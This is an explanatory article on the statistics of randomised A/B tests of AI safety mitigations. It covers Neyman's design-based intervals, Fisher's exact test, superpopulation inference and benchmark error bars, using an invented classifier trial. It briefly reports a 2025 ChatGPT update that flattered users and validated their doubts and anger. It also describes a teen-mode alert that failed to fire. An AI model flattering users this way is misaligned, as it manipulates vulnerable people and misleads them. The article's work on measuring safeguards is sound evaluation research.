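# Subgroup effects in randomised tests of AI safety mitigations: design-based estimates and the problem of small subgroups

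## What is a randomised test of a safety mitigation?

In a randomised test of a safety mitigation, the company that runs an AI assistant switches a protective measure on for a random selection of users, leaves it off for the rest, and compares how often something goes wrong in the two groups. Doctors call this design a randomised controlled trial, and software companies usually call it an A/B test. It estimates the average effect across all the users in the test. Companies and regulators may also want to know the effect on particular groups, such as children or people in a mental health crisis, but it is much less clear that the same experiment can measure this.

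### What mitigations do

A mitigation is a measure meant to make an assistant's behaviour safer. Many mitigations start with a classifier, which Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, defines as a small AI model that scans conversations as they happen. An input classifier scans what the user has typed, and an output classifier scans the reply, in some systems while the main model is still writing it. The company must also decide what happens when a classifier detects something. For weapons and large cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists blocking or modifying the response, ending the session, sending the conversation to a human reviewer and, in severe cases, contacting law enforcement. Other actions are much milder. For example, when a classifier on Claude.ai detects talk of suicide or self-harm, Anthropic shows the user a banner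 with helplines.

A system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Companies like to put safety guidance there because they can change it quickly, without retraining the model. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday and began withdrawing the model the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

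Routing changes which model answers a request, but not the request itself. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that conversations with signs of acute distress would go to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before replying, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a request that trips the biology classifier on Fable 5 goes to Opus 5, which has less knowledge of dangerous biology. A "safer" model can therefore be either more careful or less capable.

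Developers typically stack these measures in layers. If a company tests one classifier and leaves every other safeguard on for everybody, the trial measures what the classifier adds to the rest. This may be close to zero even for an excellent classifier if the model already refuses most of the requests that the classifier would catch. Every classifier also has a threshold, and lowering it catches more dangerous content but blocks more harmless requests, so a trial of a mitigation usually has a downside to measure as well as a benefit.

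### Why before and after is not enough

The simplest way to judge a mitigation is to switch it on for everybody and compare the weeks before with the weeks after, but an assistant usually changes in other ways during that time. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reported 65 to 80 per cent fewer undesired responses than with the company's August model. Alongside the new model, OpenAI had expanded access to crisis hotlines, rerouted sensitive conversations and added reminders to take breaks. The rerouting itself also changed, with many of these conversations going to the faster GPT-5 Instant instead of the reasoning model (OpenAI, 2025). Drift alone is unlikely to explain a fall that large, but the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed.

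The users and their behaviour change too. The average age may drop when a school term starts, a newspaper story about chatbots and suicide may lead worried people to try one, or someone may post a new way around the safeguards. OpenAI cautioned that its estimates of how common such conversations are could shift materially as its definitions, its methods and its users' behaviour change. Companies also tend to add safeguards after a bad spell, and if the spell was partly due to chance, it will ease even without them.

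When a company launches a mitigation to a whole group at once, no comparable users are left without it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* describes a version of ChatGPT with stronger protections that applies automatically to every user who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. The only teenagers without the protections are then those the system has failed to identify as under 18, and they probably differ from the others in many ways.

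### Arms and potential outcomes

Random assignment avoids this problem because both groups go through the same week. The random draw creates groups called arms. The treated arm gets the mitigation and the control arm does not. News stories, school terms and new tricks reach both arms alike, and only the draw decides who is in which arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) calls random assignment the only credible way to estimate the effect of making AI available. The paper is about giving people access to AI, but the same reasoning applies to mitigations. It also recommends pinning the model version throughout the study. An update halfway through would reach both arms at once, so nobody would mistake it for an effect of the mitigation, but the result would describe a mixture of two models.

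To say what "effect" means, statisticians give every user two potential outcomes: the result the user would have with the mitigation and the result the same user would have without it. For user *i* they write these as Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0). The effect on that user is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), and nobody ever observes it, because each user is in one arm only. (The notation also assumes that one user's assignment does not change another user's outcome.) The average effect over N users is

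average effect = (1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)].

Take four imaginary users, with 1 for a user who receives a harmful response and 0 for one who does not.

| User | Without the mitigation | With the mitigation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mitigation helps A and makes no difference to the others, so the average effect is −0.25. A company that treats two of the four users cannot see the whole table, because it observes each user's outcome either with the mitigation or without it. It estimates the average effect by subtracting the control arm's average outcome from the treated arm's. There are six ways to choose which two users to treat. Treating A and B gives an estimate of +0.5, as if the mitigation did harm. Treating C and D gives −1. The other four choices give −0.5 twice and 0 twice. None of these estimates equals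 the true effect, but their average does, so statisticians call the estimate unbiased.

The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimates over all possible draws, or roughly how far a typical estimate falls from their average. Here it is about 0.48, nearly twice the effect, so a trial of four users is too small to be useful. The standard error shrinks as the arms get larger. A real company sees only one draw, so it has to estimate the standard error from how much outcomes vary within each arm.

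A confidence interval is a range around the estimate, usually extending about two standard errors in each direction. Its coverage is the share of possible random assignments in which the range contains the true average effect. A 95% interval is valid if its coverage is at least 95%. Coverage is a property of the procedure across all possible assignments. The single interval that the company reports either contains the true effect or doesn't, and nobody can tell which from the interval alone.

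### Two ways to randomise

Under complete randomisation, the company fixes the number of treated users in advance and gives every group of that size the same chance of selection. The four-user example worked this way. The method needs a full list of users before the trial begins.

Large online services often find it easier to assign each user independently, as if by a separate coin toss, which statisticians call Bernoulli randomisation. The company joins each user's account number to a string of characters picked at random for the experiment, then feeds the result to a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a scrambled-looking number. Users whose number falls in the lower half of the range get the mitigation. This method needs no master list, lets new users join midway, and puts a returning user in the same arm every time. The randomness comes entirely from the string, so a company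 that used one string for all its experiments would keep putting the same people in the treated arm.

If Bernoulli randomisation assigns each of 200,000 users to treatment with probability 1/2, the number treated will be within about 440 of 100,000 in 95% of draws. This variation is trivial for the trial as a whole but matters more in small groups of users. Complete randomisation does little to reduce it in those groups, because it fixes the total number of treated users but not, for example, the number of treated minors.

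### What an average can hide

"Mean effects can mask harm to subgroups," Kelly and colleagues warn, and deployed mitigations give reason for concern. Anthropic knowingly launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that it could release the model for everything else. Someone using the model to write software would hardly have noticed, while someone who wanted help with lab results was repeatedly sent to the weaker model. An update in August 2026 cut these biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing, which gives some idea of how many requests the first version had diverted. An average over all users would probably have made the burden on people with biology questions look slight.

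A mitigation can also fail the people who need it most. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests at Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children and media. A tester posing as a 13-year-old, on an account linked to a parent, talked about harming herself for 15 minutes without triggering the promised alert to the parent. Longer conversations, of up to an hour, about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder also triggered no alert. A few staged accounts are not enough to estimate a failure rate, but the alert failed for exactly the users OpenAI built it for. OpenAI has separately acknowledged that its blocking sometimes fails because the classifier underestimates how severe the content is.

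A mitigation could work less well for speakers of a language that the developers tested little. A classifier trained mostly on English may miss a plain threat in Amharic and also block a harmless Amharic idiom. Some differences in how safeguards treat users are deliberate. Anthropic is adding signals of how much it trusts an account to the safeguards on its Opus models, so two people who send the same request may get different treatment.

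OpenAI ran an A/B test of the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 before launching it. It judged the test on aggregate measures such as thumbs up and thumbs down, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. The main fault was that none of the test's outcomes measured flattery. Averaging across users would not have helped, because if validation is pleasant for most people and dangerous for a few, the average mainly reflects the majority.

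### An invented trial

The following trial and its results are invented. A company wants to test a new output classifier that blocks responses that break company safety policy. It selects 200,000 users and uses complete randomisation to turn the classifier on for exactly 100,000 of them for one week. All other safeguards stay on in both arms. The outcome is whether a user received at least one policy-breaking response during the week, and a separate automated grader scores both arms in the same way.

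In the control arm, 8,000 users (8%) received such a response, compared with 4,000 (4%) in the treated arm, so the estimated average effect is −4 percentage points. This outcome does not distinguish between a user who received one such response and a user who received fifty. It also does not include harmless replies that the classifier blocked, so a classifier that blocked every reply would achieve the best possible result, 0%.

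Before the draw, the company also wrote down which users belonged to two groups of special concern.

| Group | Users in the trial | Expected in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200,000 | 100,000 (exact) |
| Known minors | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Users with earlier explicit signs of suicidal planning | 300 | 150 |
| Users in both groups | 15 | 7.5 |

"Known" minors are those whom the company's records showed to be under 18 when the trial began. Others will have gone unnoticed. The 300 are 0.15% of the users, which matches OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users whose conversations include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The invented company looked only at conversations from before the trial, because the classifier might change what people say later. The group consists of users whom a detector flagged, and some of them were never in danger. OpenAI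 compares detecting such conversations to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The overall figure of −4 points is compatible with very different effects on individual users and subgroups. Taken at face value, the two rates fit a classifier that prevents a bad response for 8,000 of the 200,000 users and harms nobody. They fit equally well a classifier that prevents one for 16,000 users and causes one for 8,000 others, perhaps because people whose first request it blocks rephrase until something worse gets through. The figure is also compatible with no effect on minors, provided the effect on everyone else is about −4.2 points. And if the classifier caused a policy-breaking response for every one of the 300 flagged users, none of whom would otherwise have had one, the average over all 200,000 would move by only 0.15 of a percentage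 point.

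## How does random assignment alone produce a confidence interval?

The estimate of −4 percentage points in the invented trial came from one random draw. Another draw of 100,000 users would have given a slightly different figure, and a confidence interval has to allow for this. The standard method goes back to a 1923 Polish paper on crop varieties, published in English as Splawa-Neyman's *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (1990). Its author later went by Jerzy Neyman, and statisticians know the method by that name.

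Neyman imagined one urn for each crop variety, with a ball in it for every plot of the field. Each ball carried the yield that the variety would give on that plot, whether or not anyone sowed it there. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn removed that plot's balls from all the others, because a plot can grow only one variety at a time. A trial of a mitigation works the same way, with users instead of plots and two urns, one for outcomes with the mitigation and one for outcomes without it.

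### What is fixed and what is random

In the invented trial, the 200,000 users and their 400,000 potential outcomes form a fixed, finite population, and only the choice of which users the company treats is random. Design-based inference relies on this randomness alone. It doesn't assume that outcomes follow a bell curve, or anything about how the users were sampled. As *Simple Standard Errors for Complicated (Quasi-)Experimental Designs* (2026) puts it, such inference is valid "regardless of how the potential outcomes were generated". In its basic form, it applies only to the users in the trial, not to a larger population.

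The design-based method needs each user to have exactly two potential outcomes, and randomisation cannot guarantee that. One requirement is no interference, meaning that a user's outcome depends only on that user's own arm, however the other users are divided between arms (Schochet, 2015, *Statistical Theory for the RCT-YES Software*). A classifier trial would break this rule if blocked users in the treatment arm found a way around the safeguards and posted it where control users could read it, or if the classifier filled up a human review queue that both arms share.

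The other requirement is that the treatment has only one version. If the company retrains the classifier on Wednesday, a user's outcome "with the mitigation" is no longer a single number, because it depends on which version the user encountered. Kelly and colleagues' advice to pin the model version therefore applies to the classifier too. Both requirements allow the effect to vary between users, as when the same classifier works well in English and badly in Amharic.

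### The difference in means and its variance

Write N for the number of users, n₁ for the number treated and n₀ for the number in the control arm. Under complete randomisation every user has the same chance of treatment, n₁/N. The treated arm's mean is the sum of Yᵢ(1) over the treated users, divided by n₁. Averaged over all possible assignments, user *i* therefore contributes

(n₁/N) × Yᵢ(1)/n₁ = Yᵢ(1)/N,

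and adding up these contributions gives the mean of Yᵢ(1) over all N users. The same steps for the control arm give the mean of Yᵢ(0). So the difference in means is unbiased in a trial of any size, as it was for the four users earlier.

Its variance depends on three quantities, each of them a fixed property of the finite population:

- S₁² is the variance of the outcomes with the mitigation, Yᵢ(1), across all N users: the sum of their squared distances from their mean, divided by N − 1.
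- S₀² is the same for the outcomes without it, Yᵢ(0).
- Sτ² is the same for the individual effects, Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). It is zero if the mitigation has the same effect on everybody.

The treated arm is a simple random sample of the N users, so the variance of its mean is (1/n₁ − 1/N)S₁², by a standard result from survey sampling. If the company treated everyone, this variance would be zero because the sample would no longer depend on chance. The variance of the control arm's mean is (1/n₀ − 1/N)S₀².

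The variance of the difference in means is the sum of these two variances plus a third term, which arises because every user who goes into one arm is missing from the other. If a draw happens to put many users who tend to get bad responses into the treated arm, the treated mean comes out too high and the control mean too low, and both errors push the estimated difference upwards. The third term is 2C/N, where C is the covariance between the two potential outcomes, a measure of how far users who do badly without the mitigation also do badly with it.

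The variance of a difference is Sτ² = S₁² + S₀² − 2C, so 2C equals S₁² + S₀² − Sτ². After this substitution, the S₁²/N and S₀²/N terms cancel and leave Neyman's formula:

variance of the estimate = S₁²/n₁ + S₀²/n₀ − Sτ²/N.

The minus sign looks odd because it means the estimate is more precise when the mitigation's effect varies more across users. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, explains this through the covariance. If the mitigation fixes the problem for users who would otherwise do badly, assigning too many of them to the treated arm no longer raises that arm's mean, so the errors in the two arms' means stop reinforcing each other.

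The formula is for complete randomisation. The company can also use it after Bernoulli randomisation by treating the arm sizes it got as fixed, because every assignment with those arm sizes was equally likely.

### The term that nobody can estimate

The treated arm is a random sample of all the users, so the variance of its observed outcomes, s₁², is an unbiased estimate of S₁². Likewise, the variance of the control arm's observed outcomes, s₀², is an unbiased estimate of S₀². But the company never observes both outcomes for the same user, so it has no sample of individual effects from which to estimate Sτ².

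More data would not determine Sτ², because the rates in the invented trial fit a classifier that helps 8,000 users and harms nobody, but also one that helps 16,000 and harms 8,000. Sτ² is about 0.04 in the first case and 0.12 in the second.

Neyman's solution was to assume the worst. He wrote the variance in terms of the correlation between the yields of two varieties on the same plot, and since he had no way to estimate it, he advised setting it to 1. Modern practice is slightly simpler and drops the Sτ²/N term altogether. That gives the Neyman variance estimate:

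s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀.

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the Neyman variance estimate. On average, this variance estimate exceeds the true variance by Sτ²/N, where Sτ² is the variance of the treatment effect across the N units. Because this excess is never negative, the interval tends to be too wide, and statisticians call it conservative.

### Six users and twenty assignments

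A trial of six users is small enough to check all this by hand. As before, 1 stands for a harmful response.

| User | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the mitigation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With the mitigation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mitigation helps users 1 and 2, fails user 3 and makes no difference to the rest, so the average effect is −1/3. The three variances are S₁² = 0.167, S₀² = 0.300 and Sτ² = 0.267. With three users in each arm, the formula gives

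0.167/3 + 0.300/3 − 0.267/6 = 0.111.

The 20 ways to choose three users out of six fall into six patterns. The table shows one assignment from each pattern and the number of assignments that give the same results.

| Treated users | Assignments like this | Estimate | Neyman variance estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 1 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 to −1.00 |
| 1, 4, 5 | 6 | −0.67 | 0.111 | −1.32 to −0.01 |
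| 1, 2, 4 | 3 | −0.33 | 0.111 | −0.99 to 0.32 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 3 | −0.33 | 0.222 | −1.26 to 0.59 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 6 | 0.00 | 0.222 | −0.92 to 0.92 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.111 | −0.32 to 0.99 |

The 20 estimates average −1/3, and their variance is 0.111, exactly as the formula predicts. The Neyman variance estimate averages 0.156. The excess of 0.044 is Sτ²/N, or 0.267/6.

The Neyman variance estimate is conservative only on average, so it can be too small for a particular assignment. When the company treats users 4, 5 and 6, everyone in the control arm gets a harmful response and nobody in the treated arm does. Outcomes don't vary within either arm, so the variance estimate is zero and the interval contains only the point estimate, which is wrong.

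### How much the excess width matters

In the invented trial, the Neyman variance estimate gives a standard error of 0.106 percentage points and an interval from −4.21 to −3.79. If the two observed rates equal the true rates, the true standard error can range from 0.096, if the classifier harms nobody, to 0.073, if it helps 16,000 users and harms 8,000. The nominal 95% interval therefore has coverage between about 97% and 99.6%.

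*A First Course in Causal Inference* reports a simulation with larger differences, using 60 treated units, 40 control units and three sets of potential outcomes. The sets contain the same outcomes with treatment and the same outcomes without it, but pair them differently. The true variance is 0.036 when the effect is equal for everyone, 0.020 when the pairing is random, and 0.007 when the highest outcomes with treatment are paired with the lowest without it. The Neyman variance estimate averages 0.036 in all three cases, and coverage is 94.7%, 98.9% and 100%, respectively.

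For a yes-or-no outcome, the variance estimate is exact only if the effect is the same for everybody, whether −1, 0 or +1. A mitigation that works for some users and not for others will always give an interval that is somewhat too wide, which can hide real effects. Neyman suspected that researchers had often dismissed real differences between crop varieties as chance because their standard errors were too large. The textbook adds that a conservative interval is a poor safeguard when the outcome is a side effect. If a classifier wrongly blocks harmless requests, a company that reports an interval stretching to zero may seem to have found no problem.

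Some of the excess is avoidable. With yes-or-no outcomes, an average effect of −4 points means the classifier changes the outcome for at least 4% of users, so Sτ² cannot be zero. *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments* (2015) subtracts the smallest value that the estimated effect allows. In the invented trial, this narrows the interval from ±0.21 points to ±0.19, but in small samples the corrected figure may understate the true variance. *Sharp bounds on the variance in randomized experiments* (2014) derives the narrowest conservative interval of this type for large trials with any kind of outcome. Few researchers use these refinements. Neyman's version is simpler and stays valid under other assumptions about the data where the refinements may fail, so it seems the better choice when the gain is only 0.02 points.

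A more common mistake is using the default standard error from regression software. Regressing the outcome on the arm gives the same estimate as subtracting the means, but the default formula in effect divides each arm's variance by the size of the other arm. This is harmless when the arms are equal in size, but it can mislead badly when the company treats only a few per cent of users. In a job-training experiment that the textbook reanalyses, the default standard error is 633 dollars and Neyman's is 671. The "HC2" option in many packages reproduces Neyman's figure exactly.

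### From a variance to an interval

The variance describes the typical size of the error. To claim that 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate give 95% coverage, the company also needs the estimates from all possible assignments to roughly follow a bell curve.

The usual central limit theorem gives an approximate bell curve for averages of many independent draws from a large population. The design-based analysis assumes no such population, and assignments are not independent, because each treated user leaves one fewer place for the others. Jaroslav Hájek proved a version for simple random samples from a finite population in 1960, and Li and Ding (2016), in *General forms of finite population central limit theorems*, extended such results to many kinds of randomised experiment. They consider a sequence of ever larger trials in which each arm keeps a substantial share of the users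 and the variances and covariance of the potential outcomes converge. They also require that the largest squared distance of any user's potential outcome from the mean, divided by N, shrinks towards zero. Under these conditions, the distribution of the estimate approaches a bell curve, and the coverage of Neyman's interval approaches a value of at least 95%.

That condition means no single user may dominate the result. Suppose the company counted bad responses instead of recording whether a user had any, and one automated account extracted 50,000 of them during the week regardless of its arm. The account would add 0.5 responses per user to the mean of whichever arm it landed in. The estimates would form two humps, one for each arm the account could join, so no bell curve would fit them. *A First Course in Causal Inference* mixes outcomes from a distribution with very extreme values into its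 simulation and finds that the bell curve fits poorly.

A yes-or-no outcome cannot produce such extreme values, but it can be too rare. Li and Ding show that the number of 1s in an arm approaches a bell curve if its variance across assignments grows without limit. A trial therefore needs many bad responses as well as many users. The invented trial, with 4,000 in one arm and 8,000 in the other, has enough of both overall, but its smallest subgroups may not.

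The theorem describes a limit and gives no number of users at which the approximation becomes good enough. The six-user trial is clearly too small. Its interval contains the true effect of −1/3 in 18 of the 20 assignments, a coverage of 90%, even though the Neyman variance estimate is too large on average. The interval misses the true effect when the company treats users 4, 5 and 6 and, narrowly, when it treats users 1, 2 and 3. An interval based on the true variance, which extends 0.65 on each side of the estimate, would miss in the same two cases. The approximation is poor because the estimate has only five possible values, too few to follow a bell curve closely.

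*Rerandomization with Diminishing Covariate Imbalance and Diverging Number of Covariates* (2021) derives a bound on the error of the bell-curve approximation under complete randomisation. *Randomization Inference with Concentration Inequalities* (2026) instead builds intervals without that approximation, using inequalities that limit how often an average can fall far from its expected value. The coverage of these intervals therefore holds in a trial of any size.

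### Fisher's exact test

The British statistician Ronald Fisher used random assignment in a different way, which needs no approximation. In *The Design of Experiments* (1935), he tested what statisticians now call the sharp null hypothesis, that the treatment affects nobody, so Yᵢ(1) = Yᵢ(0) for every user.

If the mitigation has no effect on anyone, each person's unseen outcome equals the one the company saw, so the company knows both. It can then calculate the difference in means under every other assignment. The p-value is the share of assignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

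Suppose the company in the six-user trial treats users 1, 4 and 5. None of them receives a harmful response, but users 2 and 3 in the control arm do, so the estimate is −0.67. Under the sharp null, users 2 and 3 would have received a harmful response in either arm. Of the 20 possible assignments, four put both of them in the control arm and give −0.67, four put both in the treated arm and give +0.67, and the other twelve give 0. Fisher's p-value is therefore 8/20, or 0.4, which is no evidence of an effect. Neyman's interval for the same data runs from −1.32 to −0.01. It excludes zero, apparently showing that the mitigation works, but it also includes impossible effects below −1. With so few users, Fisher's test is more trustworthy than Neyman's interval.

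If the sharp null is true, the p-value will be 0.05 or lower in at most 5% of assignments, whatever the size of the trial and however extreme the outcomes. But an exact test can still have little power to detect an effect when the trial is small. With three users in each arm, even the most lopsided result has a p-value of 1/20 if the company tests for an effect in one direction only, and 2/20 if it tests in both.

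The invented trial has far too many possible assignments to list, but the calculation is still easy. Under the sharp null, the same 12,000 users would have received a bad response however they were assigned. Random assignment would put about 6,000 of them in each arm, with a standard deviation of about 53. The treated arm had 4,000, nearly 38 standard deviations below the expected number.

Rejecting the sharp null shows only that the classifier changed the outcome for somebody. A company usually wants to know the average effect. The hypothesis that this average is zero is called the weak null. A classifier that helps 500 users and harms 500 others satisfies the weak null but not the sharp one. Textbooks have therefore long treated Fisher's test as an exact test of the sharp null, which few people are interested in testing.

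Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen proved in *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* (2026) that Fisher's test based on the difference in means is also valid for the weak null, in a trial of any size, if the outcome is yes-or-no, randomisation is complete and the arms are of equal size. The invented trial and the six-user trial both meet these conditions. If the arms are unequal, doubling the one-sided p-value keeps the test valid. For other kinds of outcome, *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (2018) recommends dividing the difference in means by its estimated standard error before running the test. The test is then still exact for the sharp null, and in large trials it also works for the weak null.

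Fisher's test produces a p-value for one possible effect. A company can get a confidence interval by repeating the test for other possible effects and keeping those it cannot reject. The usual shortcut assumes that the effect is the same for every user. This assumption fails for a yes-or-no outcome, where each user's effect must be −1, 0 or 1, so an average effect of −4 percentage points cannot be the effect on every user. To get an exact interval for such an outcome, the company has to search through the possible tables of potential outcomes instead. Exact intervals are most useful when bad responses are rare.

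## Which users does the interval speak for?

Random assignment alone justifies the interval from −4.21 to −3.79 percentage points, but only for the 200,000 users in the invented trial and the week in which it ran. The company would rather know what the classifier will do for next month's users. Many analysts therefore assume that the trial's users are a random sample from a much larger population, called the superpopulation, and interpret the interval as a range for the average effect in that population.

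### Two claims with the same interval

Suppose the 200,000 users really were independent random draws from an endless population. Write V₁ and V₀ for the variances of outcomes with and without the mitigation in that population, and Vτ for the variance of the individual effects. Chance now enters twice. The draw of users makes the average effect in the trial differ a little from the average effect in the population, which adds a variance of Vτ/N. The random assignment adds Neyman's variance, which averages V₁/n₁ + V₀/n₀ − Vτ/N over all the samples that the company might have drawn. The total is

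(V₁/n₁ + V₀/n₀ − Vτ/N) + Vτ/N = V₁/n₁ + V₀/n₀.

The term that nobody can estimate has cancelled out. The company estimates V₁ and V₀ with the observed variances s₁² and s₀², which gives s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀, the Neyman variance estimate again. Ding, Li and Miratrix (2017), in *Bridging Finite and Super Population Causal Inference*, use this decomposition to show that variance formulas derived from an imaginary population remain valid, if somewhat conservative, for the users in the trial, whether or not anyone sampled them.

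If the classifier in the invented trial harms nobody, random assignment contributes a standard error of 0.096 points, and drawing the users from a larger population would contribute another 0.044. Because the squares add, the combined standard error is 0.106, which the company reports whether or not it assumes its users are a sample. Dropping that assumption therefore changes which users the interval describes, but not the interval itself. The interval has coverage of about 95% for the effect in a superpopulation and somewhat more for the effect among the trial's own users. The company cannot find out how much more by reshuffling the arms in its own data, because half of the potential outcomes are missing. *On the Use of Design-Based Simulations* (2026) warns that such simulations need not recover the true coverage.

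The one small exception is the slightly narrower interval from *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments*, which depends on subtracting part of Sτ²/N. The variance for a superpopulation claim has no such term to subtract, so a company making that claim has to use the wider interval.

Real companies often fall between the two cases, with a population that is large but not endless. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, give the general formula. If the company picks its N trial users at random from M users in all, the variance of the estimate around the average effect on all M is

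S₁²/n₁ + S₀²/n₀ − Sτ²/M,

with the three variances now taken over the M users. When everybody is in the trial, M equals N and this is Neyman's formula. With 100 million users and 200,000 in the trial, the last term is 500 times smaller than in Neyman's formula and makes no practical difference.

Even when a test includes every user, the classifier's effect is uncertain, because the logs record each user's outcome in only one arm. Abadie and colleagues distinguish causal quantities like this effect from descriptive ones. A company with complete logs knows exactly how much more often minors received bad responses than adults did last week, so the standard error of that difference should be zero.

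### Is the larger population real?

Many statisticians regard the superpopulation as a fiction. Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort (2025), in *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach*, call sampling from one "largely allegorical", and Ding and colleagues describe the assumption as typically untenable. Schochet, writing about trials in schools, notes that researchers usually choose sites that are willing and suitable, and that the pupils who consent may differ from those who don't. Anyone who assumes a superpopulation is then generalising to an undefined population.

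The assumption is more natural in some fields than in others. *Causal Inference in Rebuilding and Extending the Recondite Bridge* (2016) gives the example of manufacturing, where engineers control the conditions and can often regard the items in an experiment as a random sample of everything the factory would make under those conditions. No company has this kind of control over who uses its assistant or what they ask.

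A decision to deploy, however, always concerns other users, or at least other weeks. Schochet concedes that policymakers may generalise from a trial whatever its report says, especially if it is their main evidence. They may find that a standard error formally covering only last month's users doesn't address their question.

AI companies are better placed than most experimenters to generalise their results, because they can draw trial users at random from their own account lists. The company then randomises both the sampling and the assignment, so the result extends to everyone on the list. If it enrols whoever opens the app during the trial week, however, daily users are almost certain to be included, while occasional users may be missed. Business customers may have contracts that rule out experiments. A random sample of the current list also leaves out anyone who signs up later.

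Abadie and colleagues advise researchers to decide what they want to know before choosing a kind of inference to match, and *Inference with few treated units* (2025) likewise says that the choice should depend on the target. For a safety trial, it seems sensible to report the effect on the trial's users as the result and to argue separately, with evidence, for extending it to other users. The company loses no precision by doing this, because the interval is equally wide either way.

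Some methods do need the sampling assumption. In *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects*, Huang, Tang and Kenney (2026) use machine learning to search trial data for subgroups that respond differently. Their proof that the search finds the right subgroups in large samples assumes that the users are independent draws from a common distribution. A company that names its subgroups in advance doesn't need to search for them, so it can do without this assumption.

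### The same problem with test questions

People who test AI models on fixed sets of questions, known as benchmarks, face a similar choice. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) proposed treating the questions as random draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" superpopulation, because researchers care about the skill behind the score and not about those particular questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published their report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, as AI 800-3 in February 2026. Unlike Miller, NIST leaves the choice to the evaluator and asks for it to be explicit.

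Miller splits the score on a question into the model's average score on it and a random part that changes each time the model answers. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across them. Miller calculates that the choice of questions then contributes a variance of 1/12 per question, and the randomness of a single answer contributes 1/6. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces only the variance from random answers. The standard errors, in percentage points, are as follows.

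| Answers per question | For these 100 questions | For all similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 2.9 |

The usual formula, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, gives the right-hand column. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, this formula is valid for generalised accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. On one, a set of difficult science questions called GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Keller and colleagues also get narrower intervals for generalised accuracy by using a statistical model of question difficulty, but this requires further assumptions.

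Benchmarks raise much the same issue as the trial. The questions can be treated as a fixed set or as a sample from a larger universe of questions. The ordinary standard error suits claims about the larger universe and is too large for claims about the fixed set. As in the trial, treating the units as a random sample is doubtful, because people write benchmark questions rather than drawing them at random.

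Benchmarks and trials differ in their source of randomness. Once a benchmark's questions are fixed, only the model's answers are random, and an evaluator can reduce the resulting uncertainty by asking each question again. In a trial with a fixed set of users, the uncertainty comes from random assignment, and the company cannot reduce it by rerunning the same week with the arms swapped. An evaluator comparing two models can also put every question to both, and Miller recommends analysing the difference question by question. With enough repeated answers, the evaluator can estimate how much the difference varies between questions. The counterpart of this variation in a trial is Sτ², which the trial cannot reveal. In the terms of Abadie and colleagues, benchmark accuracy is descriptive and the effect of a mitigation on users is causal.

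### When the assistant's answers are random

We have assumed so far that every user has two fixed outcomes, but an assistant's responses are partly random. The same person typing the same message could receive a policy-breaking response one time and a harmless one the next. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) lists further sources of randomness in online services, including other experiments running at the same time, supporting algorithms and server updates.

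One answer is to keep the same analysis. *A First Course in Causal Inference* notes that the analyst can condition on potential outcomes even if they are random. In the invented trial, this means treating the responses the assistant would have given each user that week, with and without the classifier, as fixed. Neyman's results then hold for those responses. But the assistant will produce new responses next week, so the company probably cares more about how the classifier changes each user's chance of a bad response.

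Write pᵢ(1) and pᵢ(0) for user *i*'s probability of receiving a bad response with and without the mitigation. The effect on expected outcomes is

(1/N) × Σ [pᵢ(1) − pᵢ(0)].

Neyman used a model of this kind in 1935. Sabbaghi and Rubin (2014) recount in *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences* that he gave each plot a fixed average yield for each treatment and added independent "technical errors", whose variance appeared in the variance of the estimate. Sabbaghi and Rubin find these errors "rather obscure" in a field of crops, but in an AI assistant they are easy to interpret as the randomness in how it samples its words.

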